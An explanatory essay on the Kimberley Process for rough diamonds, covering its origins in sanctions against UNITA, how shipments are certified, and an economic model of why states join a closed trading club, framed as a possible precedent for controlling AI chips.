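# The Kimberley Process as a closed trading club, and whether AI chips could be traded the same way

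## From UN sanctions on Angola's rebels to the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is a forum of governments, diamond companies and civil society groups that runs an international certification scheme for rough (unpolished) diamonds. Under the scheme, which began on 1 January 2003, a government certifies each shipment of rough diamonds leaving its territory as free of "conflict diamonds", stones that rebel movements use to finance war against legitimate governments. States in the scheme trade rough diamonds only with one another. The KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) reports 54 participants representing 81 countries as of November 2014, with the European Union and its member states counted as one participant.

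The Kimberley Process is relevant to AI policy because it is a working example of a closed trading club, a group of states that trade a good with one another under common rules and refuse to trade it with outsiders. Like diamonds, the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models are small, expensive and easy to resell, and a government that wants to control who gets them faces some of the same problems as one that wants to keep rebel diamonds off the market. The diamond club grew out of the United Nations' failed attempt to block sales of diamonds from one rebel army in Angola.

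### How rough diamonds reach the market

Natural diamonds are mined either from kimberlite, the rock of ancient volcanic pipes, or from alluvial deposits, the sand and gravel into which rivers have washed the stones. Mining a pipe is an industrial operation in which a company digs a pit or shaft, crushes the ore and picks out the diamonds, and it can fence the whole site. Working river gravel takes little more than a sieve, a pan and labour. Artisanal mining of this kind can spread over long stretches of river, and where an armed group holds the ground, the government cannot supervise the mining and the group can take a share from every digger.

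Exporters pack the mined stones into shipments, and officials of the exporting country value them. Traders in centres such as Antwerp sort gem stones from industrial ones, and cutters, mainly in India, Belgium, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, polish the gems. In the 1990s the mining group De Beers dominated the middle of this chain. *The Heart of the Matter* (Smillie, Gberie and Hazleton, 2000), a study of Sierra Leone's diamonds, reports that the group's London sales arm bought stones from De Beers mines and the open market and sold them ten times a year to 160 chosen buyers. The buyers received mixed parcels, which could combine stones from several countries.

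Armed groups like diamonds because they are valuable for their weight and easy to store and sell. Smillie and his co-authors put the average price of Sierra Leonean stones at $270 a carat in 1996 dollars. A carat is a fifth of a gram, so a kilogram was worth about $1.35 million. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), which covers Angola, notes that diamonds are light, indestructible and easy to sell, whereas tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in banknotes are a burden to store and guard.

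The diamond industry said in public that nobody could tell where a stone came from. The campaign group Global Witness replied in *A Rough Trade*, published in December 1998, that leading experts could often identify the exact mine. Both sides had a point. An expert looking at the unmixed output of one mine has a pattern to work from, but that pattern is lost once a trader mixes the stones with others or a cutter polishes them. The UN's experts judged that diamonds already inside Antwerp were virtually impossible to trace.

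### UNITA's diamonds and Resolution 1173

UNITA, the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola, had fought the country's MPLA government since independence in 1975. During the Cold War it relied partly on foreign backing. When that ended, both sides needed their own money, which the government got from oil and UNITA from diamonds. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, lost the first round of the 1992 presidential election, rejected the result and went back to war.

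From then on, by Global Witness's estimate, UNITA controlled 60 to 70 per cent of Angola's diamond production and earned at least $3.72 billion from it between 1992 and 1998. The yearly estimates start at $600 million in 1992, peak at $700 million in both 1996 and 1997, and fall to $200 million in 1998. They are rough, and Global Witness conceded that nobody could record such sales precisely. Its own figures add up to some $2.8 billion by the end of 1996, but it also quoted the Economist Intelligence Unit, which late that year put UNITA's takings at about $1.5 billion for much of the war's latest phase, still enough to equip an army.

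The UN's experts pieced together how UNITA got its diamonds from the accounts of defectors and other witnesses. UNITA worked some mines itself, using its own people or requisitioned labour. It also took a share of what independent diggers found and licensed outside buyers to operate on its territory for a commission. To buy weapons, it made up parcels of diamonds worth $4 million to $5 million each, which its valuers and the arms broker's valuers priced together. One early supplier was a South African arms dealer. His brother, a diamond trader and former De Beers client, met UNITA's valuers once the weapons side of a deal was settled. Savimbi also gave diamonds to friendly politicians and kept UNITA's reserves in them, especially after the UN moved against its bank accounts.

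The Security Council banned arms and fuel sales to UNITA in 1993 and restricted its officials' travel and its foreign offices in 1997. *Security Council resolution 1173 (1998) on the situation in Angola*, adopted in June 1998, obliged all states to prohibit "the direct or indirect import" of Angolan diamonds without a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. It also provided for a ban on selling mining equipment to areas outside the government's control. The measures took effect on 1 July 1998, and a European Union regulation made the diamond ban law in Belgium, home of the Antwerp market.

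Within six months of the ban, Global Witness described a loophole in it. Only diamonds imported as Angolan needed the certificate. A smuggler could therefore take UNITA's diamonds into Zambia and sell them as Zambian or Congolese, and importers had no duty to verify the true origin of diamonds declared as coming from neighbouring countries. Global Witness proposed amending the resolution to require a certificate of origin for all traded diamonds, from any country. The same requirement is central to the later Kimberley Process.

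The UN's experts had no doubt that some of UNITA's diamonds also left Angola under genuine government certificates. Five licensed companies bought diamonds through large numbers of subcontractors, who worked on commission and so had good reason not to ask where a stone came from. By the time the stones reached the capital, Luanda, nobody could tell which ones came from rebel areas.

### The Fowler Report

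Those experts were commissioned because Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Council's Angola sanctions committee, had pressed for an inquiry. Their March 2000 report is commonly known by his name, although he told journalists that he had not been involved in writing it, according to the United Nations (2000) summary of the briefing. The ten-member panel, led by the Swedish diplomat Anders Möllander, visited nearly 30 countries and made 39 recommendations.

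According to the panel, UNITA was able to sell its diamonds because it held rich deposits, had safe places in other countries to make deals, and could sell easily in Antwerp. Before a sale in Burkina Faso, Savimbi would typically telephone President Blaise Compaoré. Someone from the president's office then met UNITA's courier and gave him an escort until he flew home. The panel found that Rwanda provided similar protection after 1998, as Zaire had under Mobutu Sese Seko until his overthrow in 1997. Witnesses also described gifts of diamonds to Mobutu, Compaoré and President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo, including a passport-sized packet for Eyadéma.

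Oversight was lax in Antwerp, which by the panel's figures handled nearly 80 per cent of the world's rough diamond trade. Traders did not have to register with the Diamond High Council, the industry body around which Belgium organised its market. About 3,500 had registered, while an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 dealers, jewellers and brokers worked in a grey market. The Belgian government and the High Council had set up a task force in 1999, but it had never met. Dealers whom the trade knew to be handling UNITA's diamonds kept their standing.

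The panel attributed this laxity to Belgian fears that traders would move to another city if Belgium alone tightened its rules. It took the fear seriously enough to recommend periodic checks in India, Israel, Britain and the United States as well. It also proposed confiscating stones whose owners could not show a legal origin, barring sanctions-breakers from the industry worldwide, and calling a conference of experts to design controls from the mine to the diamond exchange.

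Some evidence suggested that pressure worked. De Beers stopped buying Angolan diamonds in October 1999, except from one mine whose output it had contracted to buy. The journalist Luke Baker reported that observers gave Global Witness part of the credit. The panel heard that UNITA then found its diamonds harder to sell and had to accept lower prices. The panel called this evidence anecdotal and had no price series to test it against.

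When Fowler presented the findings on 15 March 2000, he admitted that naming sitting presidents breached diplomatic custom. Britain, Namibia and Angola supported the report, according to the United Nations (2000) summary of the debate. France thought it vague in places and wanted the accused states to have a chance to respond, and Tunisia would have preferred to avoid accusations for the time being. The accused states were angrier. In the verbatim record of that afternoon, the UN Security Council's *The situation in Angola* (2000), they repeatedly brought up the leaks to the press and the panel's reliance on UNITA defectors, several of whom had since joined the Angolan army.

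Some of these objections have merit. The panel had promised to name political leaders only when it had direct evidence corroborated by at least two other credible sources. Burkina Faso's ambassador pointed out that the panel quoted only one witness on payments to Compaoré, the defector General Jacinto Bandua. The panel referred to "a large number of sources" for these payments but identified no others, so readers cannot check whether it followed its rule. Togo's ambassador asked whether the alleged gifts of diamonds came before or after the ban of June 1998. Togo's point holds for the one packet that the panel dated, which changed hands in late 1993, when no diamond sanctions existed.

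Togo's point about dates does not answer the more serious charge against Eyadéma. The panel accused him of supplying end-user certificates, in which a government declares itself the final recipient of a weapons shipment, so that brokers could buy arms for UNITA after Mobutu's fall in 1997. The arms embargo had already been in force for four years. Bulgaria, which the panel identified as the main source of UNITA's recent weapons, also denied everything, but Möllander told RFE/RL that the affair was a serious obstacle to Bulgaria's hopes of joining the EU.

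The Council acted on the diamond proposals within weeks. In Resolution 1295 of 18 April 2000, it welcomed a proposal for experts to meet and devise controls on diamonds from their point of origin onwards (United Nations, 2000).

### Sierra Leone and Liberia

Diamonds also helped sustain a war in Sierra Leone, where the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) had been fighting since 1991. By 1999 the war had killed more than 75,000 people and driven half the population from their homes. *Diamonds and Human Security* (Partnership Africa Canada, 2000) recounts that the rebels smuggled diamonds into neighbouring Liberia and received arms in exchange.

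What made the study so awkward for the trade was a simple comparison. Smillie and colleagues set West African production and export figures beside the imports that the Diamond High Council had recorded in Belgium:

| Country | Production or official exports | Belgian imports on record |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 8,500 carats exported in 1998 | 770,000 carats in 1998 |
| Liberia | Capacity of 100,000 to 150,000 carats a year | Over 6 million carats a year on average, 1994–1998 |
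| Ivory Coast | Industry closed since the mid-1980s | Over 1.5 million carats a year on average, 1995–1997 |

These gaps arose because the High Council recorded the last country to export a stone as its origin. They are strong evidence that the labels were false, but much weaker evidence of how much the RUF earned. Sierra Leone's official output had never been much above two million carats a year, so most of the six million "Liberian" carats cannot have come from there. Some stones reportedly came from as far away as Russia and Angola. Tax evaders and ordinary smugglers used the same route as the rebels.

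In July 2000 the Security Council placed controls on Sierra Leone's diamonds like those it had used for Angola's. Resolution 1306 required states to refuse all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone until its government had a working system of certificates of origin, and after that to admit only certified stones. Sellers without a certificate could still pass their stones off as Liberian, so in 2001 the Council banned imports of all rough diamonds from Liberia, whether or not they had been mined there.

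Each measure closed one route, but diamonds could still leave the war zone through neighbours such as Guinea and Ivory Coast, and customs officers in Antwerp had no document to demand for stones from most of the world. The Council of the European Union, which had written such bans into its own law, conceded in the preamble to *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) that the sanctions on Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia had neither stopped the flow of conflict diamonds nor ended the wars. In December 2002 the Security Council still found it necessary to extend the Sierra Leone ban, as the NGO Global Policy Forum noted.

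### From Kimberley to Interlaken

By then a broader solution was nearly ready. In May 2000 the South African government had invited the main producing and trading states, diamond companies and NGOs to the mining town of Kimberley. The talks that followed became known as the Kimberley Process. In December 2000 the UN General Assembly backed them in Resolution 55/56, which called for a simple and workable scheme based on national certificates and internationally agreed minimum standards. The negotiations lasted 30 months and ended at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, when the participants adopted the certification scheme.

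The three groups in the negotiations wanted different things. Governments of producing countries wanted to protect their export revenue. Southern African producers in particular had said, while the Fowler panel was at work, that they feared measures aimed at Angola might harm an industry on which their economies depended. States fighting a rebellion wanted to cut off the rebels' income. For Belgium, common rules removed the old objection to strict ones, since a trader who left Antwerp would face the same requirements in Tel Aviv or Mumbai.

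Companies feared a consumer boycott. The KP Civil Society Coalition estimates that conflict diamonds made up as much as 15 per cent of world production in the mid and late 1990s. A boycott also threatened sales of the rest, at least 85 per cent, because jewellers could not prove to buyers that a diamond had not come from rebels. A certificate would at least give them some evidence. In July 2000 the industry's main associations founded the World Diamond Council to represent them in the talks.

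More than 200 NGOs joined the campaign, which sought what Global Witness had asked for in 1998, a control on every rough diamond. Their leverage was the threat of a boycott, which they had reason to use sparingly because a collapse in demand would have hurt Botswana and Namibia as well as UNITA. In the finished scheme, only governments make decisions. Industry and civil society are observers without a vote, but they serve on working groups and join the teams that inspect participants.

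The Kimberley Process is based on a political commitment rather than a treaty. States that join commit to passing laws that meet the scheme's minimum standards, and those national laws then bind traders. The scheme's founding text stresses state sovereignty and allows for differences in how countries mine and trade. This looser form suited governments that would not have accepted an outside authority over their mines. It also allowed the scheme to start less than two months after the Interlaken meeting, whereas a treaty would have needed ratification by dozens of governments. However, the commitment creates no obligation under international law, and enforcement against smugglers depends on each participant's own laws and police.

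The European Union, for example, put the commitment into law on 20 December 2002, when its Council adopted a regulation that forbids the import of rough diamonds without a participant's certificate. The regulation left each member state to set the penalties. The import and export controls would not apply until the participants had agreed on a common start date.

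## How a shipment of rough diamonds is certified

The core document of the Kimberley Process, which governments adopted at Interlaken, requires each participant to export rough diamonds only in tamper-resistant containers with a certificate, and to refuse imports that arrive without a certificate. Each participant must also run controls within its territory designed to keep conflict diamonds out of these shipments.

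Each certificate has a unique number that begins with the issuing country's code. Officials enter the dates of issue and expiry, the issuing authority, the exporter and importer, the number of parcels, the weight in carats, the value in US dollars and the customs code. When the shipment arrives, the importing authority must promptly confirm receipt to the exporting authority, giving the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight and the details of the exporter and importer. The importing country must also keep the original certificate accessible for at least three years.

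The internal controls are much looser. Licences for miners, trading records and inspections of opened containers appear in an annex of recommendations, which participants need to take into account only "where appropriate". The certificate also describes a whole shipment of one or more parcels, and the core document defines a parcel as diamonds that are not individualised.

### From the river to Freetown

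Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone finds a two-carat diamond in river gravel. He sells it to a local dealer, who sells it to an exporter in the capital, Freetown. The exporter collects 400 carats of rough diamonds for a buyer in Dubai.

No official is present at the first sale. The core document recommends that governments license every artisanal digger and record his name, address, nationality or residence status, and the area where he may dig. It also recommends a law obliging buyers to record their clients' names and the amount and value of the stones each day, and to keep those records for five years. A government that does all this can spot a digger who sells more than his plot could plausibly yield. But it cannot tell where a particular stone came from, because the dealer has only the digger's word. Someone who carried the stone across the border from Guinea, or bought it from an armed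 group, could sell it to the same dealer through a licensed friend.

The exporter then takes his 400 carats to the government's exporting authority. Officials weigh the stones, value them at $100,000 and seal the container. They enter the value and the country of origin, Sierra Leone, on the certificate and validate it. Naming the country of origin is compulsory when all the stones in a parcel come from one country. The core document encourages officials to ask the exporter to declare that the stones are not conflict diamonds, and recommends that they email the details ahead to Dubai.

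At this point the certificate is good evidence that a Sierra Leonean authority examined a parcel of this weight, accepted the exporter's account of it and sealed it. Every certificate carries a standard statement that the diamonds have been "handled in accordance with" the scheme, but it doesn't identify the digger, the dealer or the river, so it is weak evidence of where the digger's stone came from.

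Freetown is still the best place to check origin, because nobody has yet mixed the stones with foreign ones. According to the Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* page, its Working Group of Diamond Experts is responsible for keeping a database of production "footprints", the typical characteristics of diamonds from artisanal and alluvial areas. Comparing a parcel with a footprint might reveal that most of its stones are foreign, but it would not reveal one smuggled two-carat stone among 400 carats.

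The value on the certificate can also be false. Suppose one family owns both the Freetown exporter and the Dubai buyer, and declares stones worth $150,000 at $100,000. This moves $50,000 of profit out of reach of Sierra Leone's tax office. An independent seller would push for a higher price, but here both sides want the low figure, and the invoice, the certificate and the weight on arrival all agree. Only a valuer who knows the stones can tell that the declared value is too low, and valuing rough diamonds is difficult enough that the Working Group has a separate subgroup for it.

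This kind of undervaluation doesn't necessarily fund rebels, so a parcel can be free of conflict diamonds and still deprive the country that mined it of revenue it is owed. But protecting producing countries' export revenue was one of the reasons the Council of the European Union gave for its 2002 regulation.

### What the importing authority checks

According to DMCC, the Dubai free zone for commodities trade, the United Arab Emirates has a single entry and exit point for rough diamonds. That makes shipments easier to supervise. However, the head of the country's Kimberley Process office is also DMCC's senior director for precious stones, so the same person runs the checks and is responsible for making Dubai attractive to diamond traders.

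The core document recommends that the importing authority inspect the seals, open the shipment and compare its contents with the certificate. If they match, the authority keeps the certificate and confirms receipt to the exporting authority in Freetown. The stones are then very probably the ones that left Sierra Leone, but the inspection gives no new information about how they reached Freetown.

If the exporter had chosen Antwerp instead, the EU regulation would have governed each of these steps. It requires unbroken seals and a validated certificate that clearly identifies the consignment. An EU authority may open every container or select containers by risk analysis, so the regulation is more lenient here than the core document's recommendation. If everything is in order, the authority confirms this on the certificate within ten working days and gives the importer a forgery-resistant copy.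 Otherwise it detains the shipment, though it may release it once someone has corrected an innocent mistake. It must report the failure within a month to the European Commission and the authority named on the certificate.

The regulation also requires national authorities to send the Commission a monthly list of certificates, with the weight, value and, where known, country of origin of each shipment. Member states must set penalties that can deprive offenders of any profit. The EU counts as one territory under the scheme, so a trader in Antwerp can send rough diamonds to another member state without a new certificate.

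### A mixed parcel leaves Dubai

The Dubai trader sorts the stones by size and quality. He combines the 400 carats from Sierra Leone with 600 carats from Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and sells the 1,000-carat parcel to a cutter in Surat, in western India. The Emirati authority seals the parcel and issues a new certificate.

The core document requires a country of origin only for unmixed parcels, so officials can leave Sierra Leone, Angola and Congo off the new certificate. The Indian authorities will record the Emirates as the country of provenance, meaning the last participant to export the stones. If the Emirati office has made its checks properly, the certificate shows that the trader could account for his stones as lawful imports. To learn where they were mined, an investigator would have to consult the trader's books and the old certificates, and even these would not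 show which stone came from which country.

IMPACT (2018), a non-governmental organisation, describes the scheme as "a certification-of-origin mechanism". That fits the certificate from Freetown but not the one from Dubai. Van Bockstael, the industry representative who chairs the Working Group of Diamond Experts, explains the difference in *Why Kimberley Process Certificates Lack a Standard Format and Layout*. Before 2003 only mining countries issued certificates, which were certificates of origin. After that, Belgium, Israel, India and other countries that mainly pass stones along needed a document too. Negotiators considered a separate "Certificate of Legitimacy" for these countries, but the participants decided to use the same type of document for every conflict-free shipment.

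The decision put all exporters on an equal footing, but it also made a trading centre's certificate look as informative as a mining country's. This made traders' records very important. The EU regulation, for instance, allows an authority to issue an export certificate only if the exporter has conclusive evidence that the diamonds entered the EU lawfully. For mixed parcels, the authority can compare quantities but can hardly match each stone to an import certificate. A dishonest trader could send 50 certified carats to a local polisher, replace them with 50 smuggled carats, and still show the right total weight.

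The Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body, warns its members that a transaction can comply with the Kimberley Process and still break the law if one of the people or companies involved is under sanctions.

### Coverage ends in Surat

India's authorities check the parcel as Dubai's did. Much of the world's rough diamond supply goes through this check, because India cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of all diamonds. Foreign mining companies may also sell rough stones in special zones in Mumbai and Surat, but those stones still need a certificate, according to the commerce secretary, Rajesh Agarwal, in ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026).

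India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, as IANS reported in *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). Agarwal put world production at less than 99 million carats. Some of the imports must therefore have come from older stocks or entered India more than once. Each extra border crossing requires another certificate, and parcels can be mixed at any stop between crossings.

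The cutter polishes the digger's stone. The scheme covers only diamonds that are unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the rough shaping of a stone before polishing). Once polished, the stone falls under a different customs code, and the cutter can export it to a jeweller in New York without a Kimberley certificate. The jeweller has no government document connecting the stone to the parcel from Dubai or to Sierra Leone.

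The scheme does not cover rough diamonds that are cut and polished in the country where they were mined (Responsible Jewellery Council, 2013). If the digger's stone had been polished in Freetown, it could have left Sierra Leone without a certificate, and a smuggler with a willing polisher would not have needed to forge one.

### Forged certificates

Each participant designs its own certificate, and by May 2026 there were 60 participants, according to The Indian Express' *Knowledge Nugget* (2026). Traders and customs officers have long complained that the variety makes fakes harder to spot. Negotiators last tried to agree on a common layout in Ottawa in early 2002, but by Van Bockstael's account, a "byzantine" discussion of the scheme's logo displaced that effort. The logo came too late to appear on the first certificates.

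The EU takes care to make its certificates hard to forge. Its regulation recommends a high-security banknote printer and specifies ink that reacts to bleach, fibres that show under ultraviolet light and a second, invisible serial number that glows red. The Commission also supplies EU authorities with specimens of other participants' certificates, stamps and signatures.

Confirming receipt also helps detect forged certificates. Most participants' certificates have a detachable section that the importing authority stamps and returns to the issuer. If someone had forged the certificate from Freetown, officials there would receive confirmation of a shipment they had never approved.

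Forgeries seem rare. In *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare, Industry Caution Is Still Recommended*, Van Bockstael counts seven alerts about false certificates in 2015, 16 in each of the next three years and seven in 2019. Participants issued 302,349 certificates over those five years, or about 4,900 for every alert. Van Bockstael thinks this is close to the true rate, because confirmation of receipt makes fakes easy to find.

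His argument is persuasive for a fake that accompanies real stones through an honest customs office. But most of the fakes in these alerts accompanied no stones. They were digital files that swindlers posing as small producers showed to inexperienced dealers. One such certificate supposedly came from Kenya, which was not a participant, and another from the United Kingdom, which used EU certificates at the time. A seller who shows a certificate before the deal closes is also suspect, because the issuing authority needs the buyer's name and address to issue one.

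So the alerts mostly measure attempts to cheat diamond dealers, and cannot show how often officials issue genuine certificates for stones that should not have been certified. Some of UNITA's diamonds had left Angola that way, and neither certificates that were harder to forge nor prompt confirmations would have stopped them.

### The System of Warranties

The diamond industry tried to cover part of the gap itself. In 2002 the World Diamond Council launched the System of Warranties, under which sellers guarantee on each invoice that the diamonds are conflict-free. Unlike the government scheme, it covers polished stones and jewellery as well as rough diamonds, according to *The Kimberley Process* by the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), the successor to the Diamond High Council.

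In the invented case, the Surat cutter would put the guarantee on his invoice to the jeweller in New York. He may base it on his own knowledge or on the written guarantee from the Dubai trader, who relied on the exporter in Freetown. The chain of guarantees therefore continues after the diamond is polished, when the certificate no longer applies. But it starts with the exporter, who bought from a dealer who took a digger's word. If the digger's account was false, each later trader can repeat it in good faith.

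The system is voluntary, but the EU regulation gives it some legal effect. A trade organisation can apply for official recognition if its members give these guarantees, keep their invoices for at least three years and hire an independent auditor to certify the records. It must also expel members who seriously break the rules. In return, the authority may accept an exporting member's signed declaration as conclusive evidence that the diamonds entered the EU lawfully.

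This saves officials from tracing every mixed parcel through old import papers, but it also means that a government certificate can rest on a trader's own statement. The authorities can demand further guarantees, and the Commission can withdraw recognition. However, an audit of invoices will mainly catch missing or contradictory paperwork, and two related firms that have agreed on a low price will have matching invoices.

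### Digital certificates

Angola's first certificate of origin, in 1998, was little more than a photocopied form. In October 2000, before the scheme began, Sierra Leone introduced a certificate with an encrypted digital counterpart and a section for confirming receipt. It passed an examination by the US Secret Service, and Van Bockstael claims that no later certificate has matched its security.

The participants returned to the idea two decades later, when the Kimberley Process announced that it would set up a subgroup on digitizing rough diamond certificates (*Separate subgroup on digitalization of rough diamonds certificates to be established*, 2021). In 2024 the United Arab Emirates, which then chaired the scheme, presented a working model. The Kimberley Process described it as a step towards certificates based on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger whose past entries are hard to alter.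 The platform, now named Verifico, launched in May 2025, and its developers intend to offer it to all participants, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Kimberley Process Chair reveals 1 billion carats diamond trade through Dubai*.

The Emirates has since issued its first live digital certificate for a shipment, Al Bayan reported in *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026). An official at the receiving end scans a QR code to check that the certificate is authentic and see who issued it and when. This addresses both forgery and the confusing variety of certificate designs. The shipment must still carry a paper certificate as well. The Emirates plans an international trial for 2027 and is inviting other participants to join, especially those that mine or trade rough diamonds, Emarat Al Youm reported in *الإمارات تصدر أول شهادة رقمية فعلية لشحنة ماس خام ضمن عملية كيمبرلي* (2026).

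The platform could also make the origins of mixed parcels clearer, because it lets officials list several countries of mining origin on one certificate, according to *WDC Drives Digitisation in the Kimberley Process* (2024), published by India's gem and jewellery export council (GJEPC). The trade publication Heera Zhaveraat reported that the vast majority of participants and observers supported listing multiple origins. The certificate from Dubai to Surat could then name Sierra Leone, Angola and Congo, but this would help an investigator only if the Dubai trader had kept accurate records.

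A digital certificate does not by itself prevent undervaluation, since officials can enter a false price on a screen as easily as on paper. Al Bayan mentions a more ambitious possibility, which would need further development and testing, of linking each shipment to independently verified data on its origin and auditable records of every later holder. Such records could track the stones through the mixing in Dubai. But the origin check would happen at import, after the digger, the dealer and the exporter had made their sales.

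## The ban on trade with outsiders and why states join

An exporter cannot lawfully sell a stone to a participant without a certificate, however little the certificate proves about where the stone came from. The core document of the Kimberley Process also bars participants from trading with outsiders, and the ban covers any shipment "imported from or exported to a non-Participant". A mining country that stays out therefore cannot sell in Antwerp or Dubai, and a polishing country that stays out cannot buy from Botswana or Russia.

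Without the ban on trade with outsiders, a government would have little commercial reason to join. It would pay for inspectors, valuers and secure containers, and then trade with the same countries as before. The ban splits the world market into participants and everyone else, and a government has to choose which group to trade with.

### A model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a state could earn V a year from rough diamonds if it traded with the whole world market. Participants make up a share m of that market, and complying with their rules costs c a year. A member trades only with other members, so it earns

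Vm − c.

An outsider trades freely with other outsiders, which is worth V(1 − m). It also recovers part of the trade with members that the ban takes away, through smuggling, home production or other means. Call the recovered fraction k, the replacement share. The outsider earns

V(1 − m) + kVm.

Joining pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by V and collecting the terms in m gives the condition

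m > (1 + c/V)/(2 − k).

The table shows the share of the market that the club must exceed before joining pays.

| Replacement share k | Free compliance (c = 0) | c = 0.1V | c = 0.3V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 65% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 100% | no club is large enough |

Even if compliance is free and smuggling is impossible, joining is worthwhile only if the club covers more than half the market, because a state that joins gives up its trade with everyone outside. This threshold rises with the cost of compliance, c, and with the replacement share, k. When c is a tenth of V and k is above 0.9, a state does better by staying out even if every other state has joined.

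In the model, each government does better by waiting until the club reaches a threshold size, so a small club tends to stay small. Once the club passes that size, each new member makes joining more attractive to the next government.

In money terms, though, a complete club leaves its members worse off than no club, since each earns V − c instead of V. The model can explain why a state joins a club that already exists or is about to start, but not why anyone would found one. Founders need a benefit outside the model, such as fewer wars or customers who keep buying diamonds.

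For simplicity, the arithmetic assumes that the value of trade is proportional to the size of the market, that no state can change m by itself, and that governments care only about money. It also assumes that members obey the ban except for the leakage in k, and that they actually pay c. A state that joins but neglects its controls pays much less, which makes membership more attractive to the states that the scheme most needs to control.

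The model also assumes a uniform market, but a mining country needs buyers and a polishing country needs sellers. Another mining country would therefore gain little by joining a club that had most of the mines but few of the buyers.

### Why diamonds passed the threshold

The founders of the diamond scheme avoided a slow start by agreeing to begin together. IDEX Online's *Interlaken Declaration On The Kimberley Process* (2002) lists 36 governments, counting the European Community as one, and commits them to a simultaneous launch on 1 January 2003. An undecided government could therefore base its decision on how many members the club would have at launch.

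The club already covered a large share of the trade, because a few countries handled most of it. *International Trade* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that four companies mined 76 per cent of the world's rough diamonds by value, mainly in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania, Russia, Canada and Australia. All seven countries were among the 36 participants. Mining countries and five trading centres (Belgium, Britain, India, Israel and the United States) together accounted for 77 per cent of rough exports in 2000. All five centres also took part, Belgium and Britain through the European Community.

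If m was 77 per cent and c a tenth of V, any state with a replacement share below about 0.57 gained by joining. This estimate is rough because export figures include the same stone each time it crosses a border, and a few mining countries were not yet on the list. But the remaining 23 per cent included exports from places that were on it, such as the United Arab Emirates. The Council of the European Union thought the negotiating countries represented "practically all" international trade in rough diamonds.

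The dominance of De Beers made exclusion especially damaging for countries that polish diamonds. According to GAO, De Beers's London sales arm marketed about 65 per cent of rough production by value, and Antwerp was the main market for the rest. Both cities were in the European Union, so the EU regulation closed both to outsiders. It allows an export certificate only when the stones are going to another participant. Traders in Antwerp's recognised exchanges also may not buy rough diamonds that originate in a non-participant, according to AWDC's *Rough diamonds*. On paper, this rules out even stones that an outsider has first sent through a friendly participant.

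The U.S. *Clean Diamond Trade Act*, which became law on 25 April 2003, orders the president to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond that has not passed through the scheme's controls. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $50,000, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to ten years. The ban could take effect only once the president had certified that a World Trade Organization waiver or a binding Security Council decision covered it. The president may exempt a country for up to a year at a time if it is taking effective steps to implement the scheme or if an exemption serves the national interest.

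The American ban could do less than the act's findings suggest. Congress described the United States as the consumer of most of the world's diamonds, but American shoppers buy polished stones, which the act does not cover. The United States imported only about $816 million of rough diamonds in fiscal year 2000, according to customs data that GAO considered unreliable, while world rough exports came to about $23 billion. An outsider could in principle polish its diamonds at home and still sell them in the United States. Congress asked the president to report each year on any evidence that people were cutting stones to get around the scheme. The European law was a much more important barrier to rough diamonds than the American one.

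American shoppers had more influence through the threat of a boycott, which the industry feared. The U.S. Congress cited the same danger in the act's findings, although De Beers put conflict diamonds at only 4 per cent of the world diamond trade, according to a 2001 article archived by Global Policy Forum.

Fear of a boycott explains why the club was founded better than it explains why any one state joined. A boycott would have reduced V for everyone, and a small trading country could have left it to others to prevent one. But the biggest producers could not rely on others to do so. Diamonds made up 79 per cent of Botswana's merchandise exports in 2000 and brought in half of its government's revenue, so its government had good reason to help set up a scheme even if some other states contributed nothing.

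### Smugglers and governments have different incentives

Diamonds are so easy to smuggle that the replacement share could be high, which would make the threshold very high. The share is probably high for a digger in West Africa, who can carry a stone across a border and sell it to a dealer in a participating country.

A government that stays out of the scheme may see most of its diamonds reach the market anyway, but lose nearly all of its revenue from them, because it collects no export tax on smuggled stones and the neighbouring country gets the credit for the export. If V stands for what the government earns, k can be close to zero even where smuggling is common. It can also be close to zero for an industrial producer such as Botswana, which could hardly have moved the $2.2 billion of rough diamonds it exported in 2000 in secret, and for a trading centre that depends on open dealing.

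This helps explain how the ban could persuade governments to join without stopping the smuggling. It also means that a long list of participants is poor evidence that conflict diamonds cannot reach the market.

The cost of joining, c, was also low. GAO criticised the draft scheme for relying heavily on voluntary participation and for making many controls only recommended or optional. The State Department agreed that improvements were needed but did not think they were possible before the launch. GAO's worry about participation proved mostly unfounded, because the ban made it expensive to refuse to join. Its criticism of the optional controls was sounder, but those controls also kept c small. If c had been 0.3V instead of 0.1V, a state with a replacement share of 0.3 would have joined only if the club had more than 76 per cent of the market, rather than 65 per cent.

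### Membership in 2003 and 2026

The full ban was delayed because several governments had trouble putting the rules into practice. In April 2003 the participants extended the period for showing that they met the minimum requirements. Rapaport News' *New List of Kimberley Process Member Countries* (2003) shows the resulting list, which had 40 entries as of 31 July 2003. Trade with countries not on the list could continue until 31 August, after which the ban applied in full.

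Eleven of the 36 governments on the Interlaken list were missing from this one nine months later, including Brazil and Ghana, which both mine diamonds. Fifteen newcomers had qualified, including Armenia, Belarus, Lebanon, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. These arrivals fit the model's prediction for a club past its threshold, but they don't prove that the ban was the reason, because the UN General Assembly was also urging states to join and the diamond industry wanted a scheme.

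The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) names 60 participants, which together represent 86 countries. A note mentions Chinese Taipei as a trading entity that also meets the requirements. Of the eleven governments missing in July 2003, six are now participants in their own right, including Brazil and Ghana, three belong through the EU, and only Burkina Faso and the Philippines are still outside.

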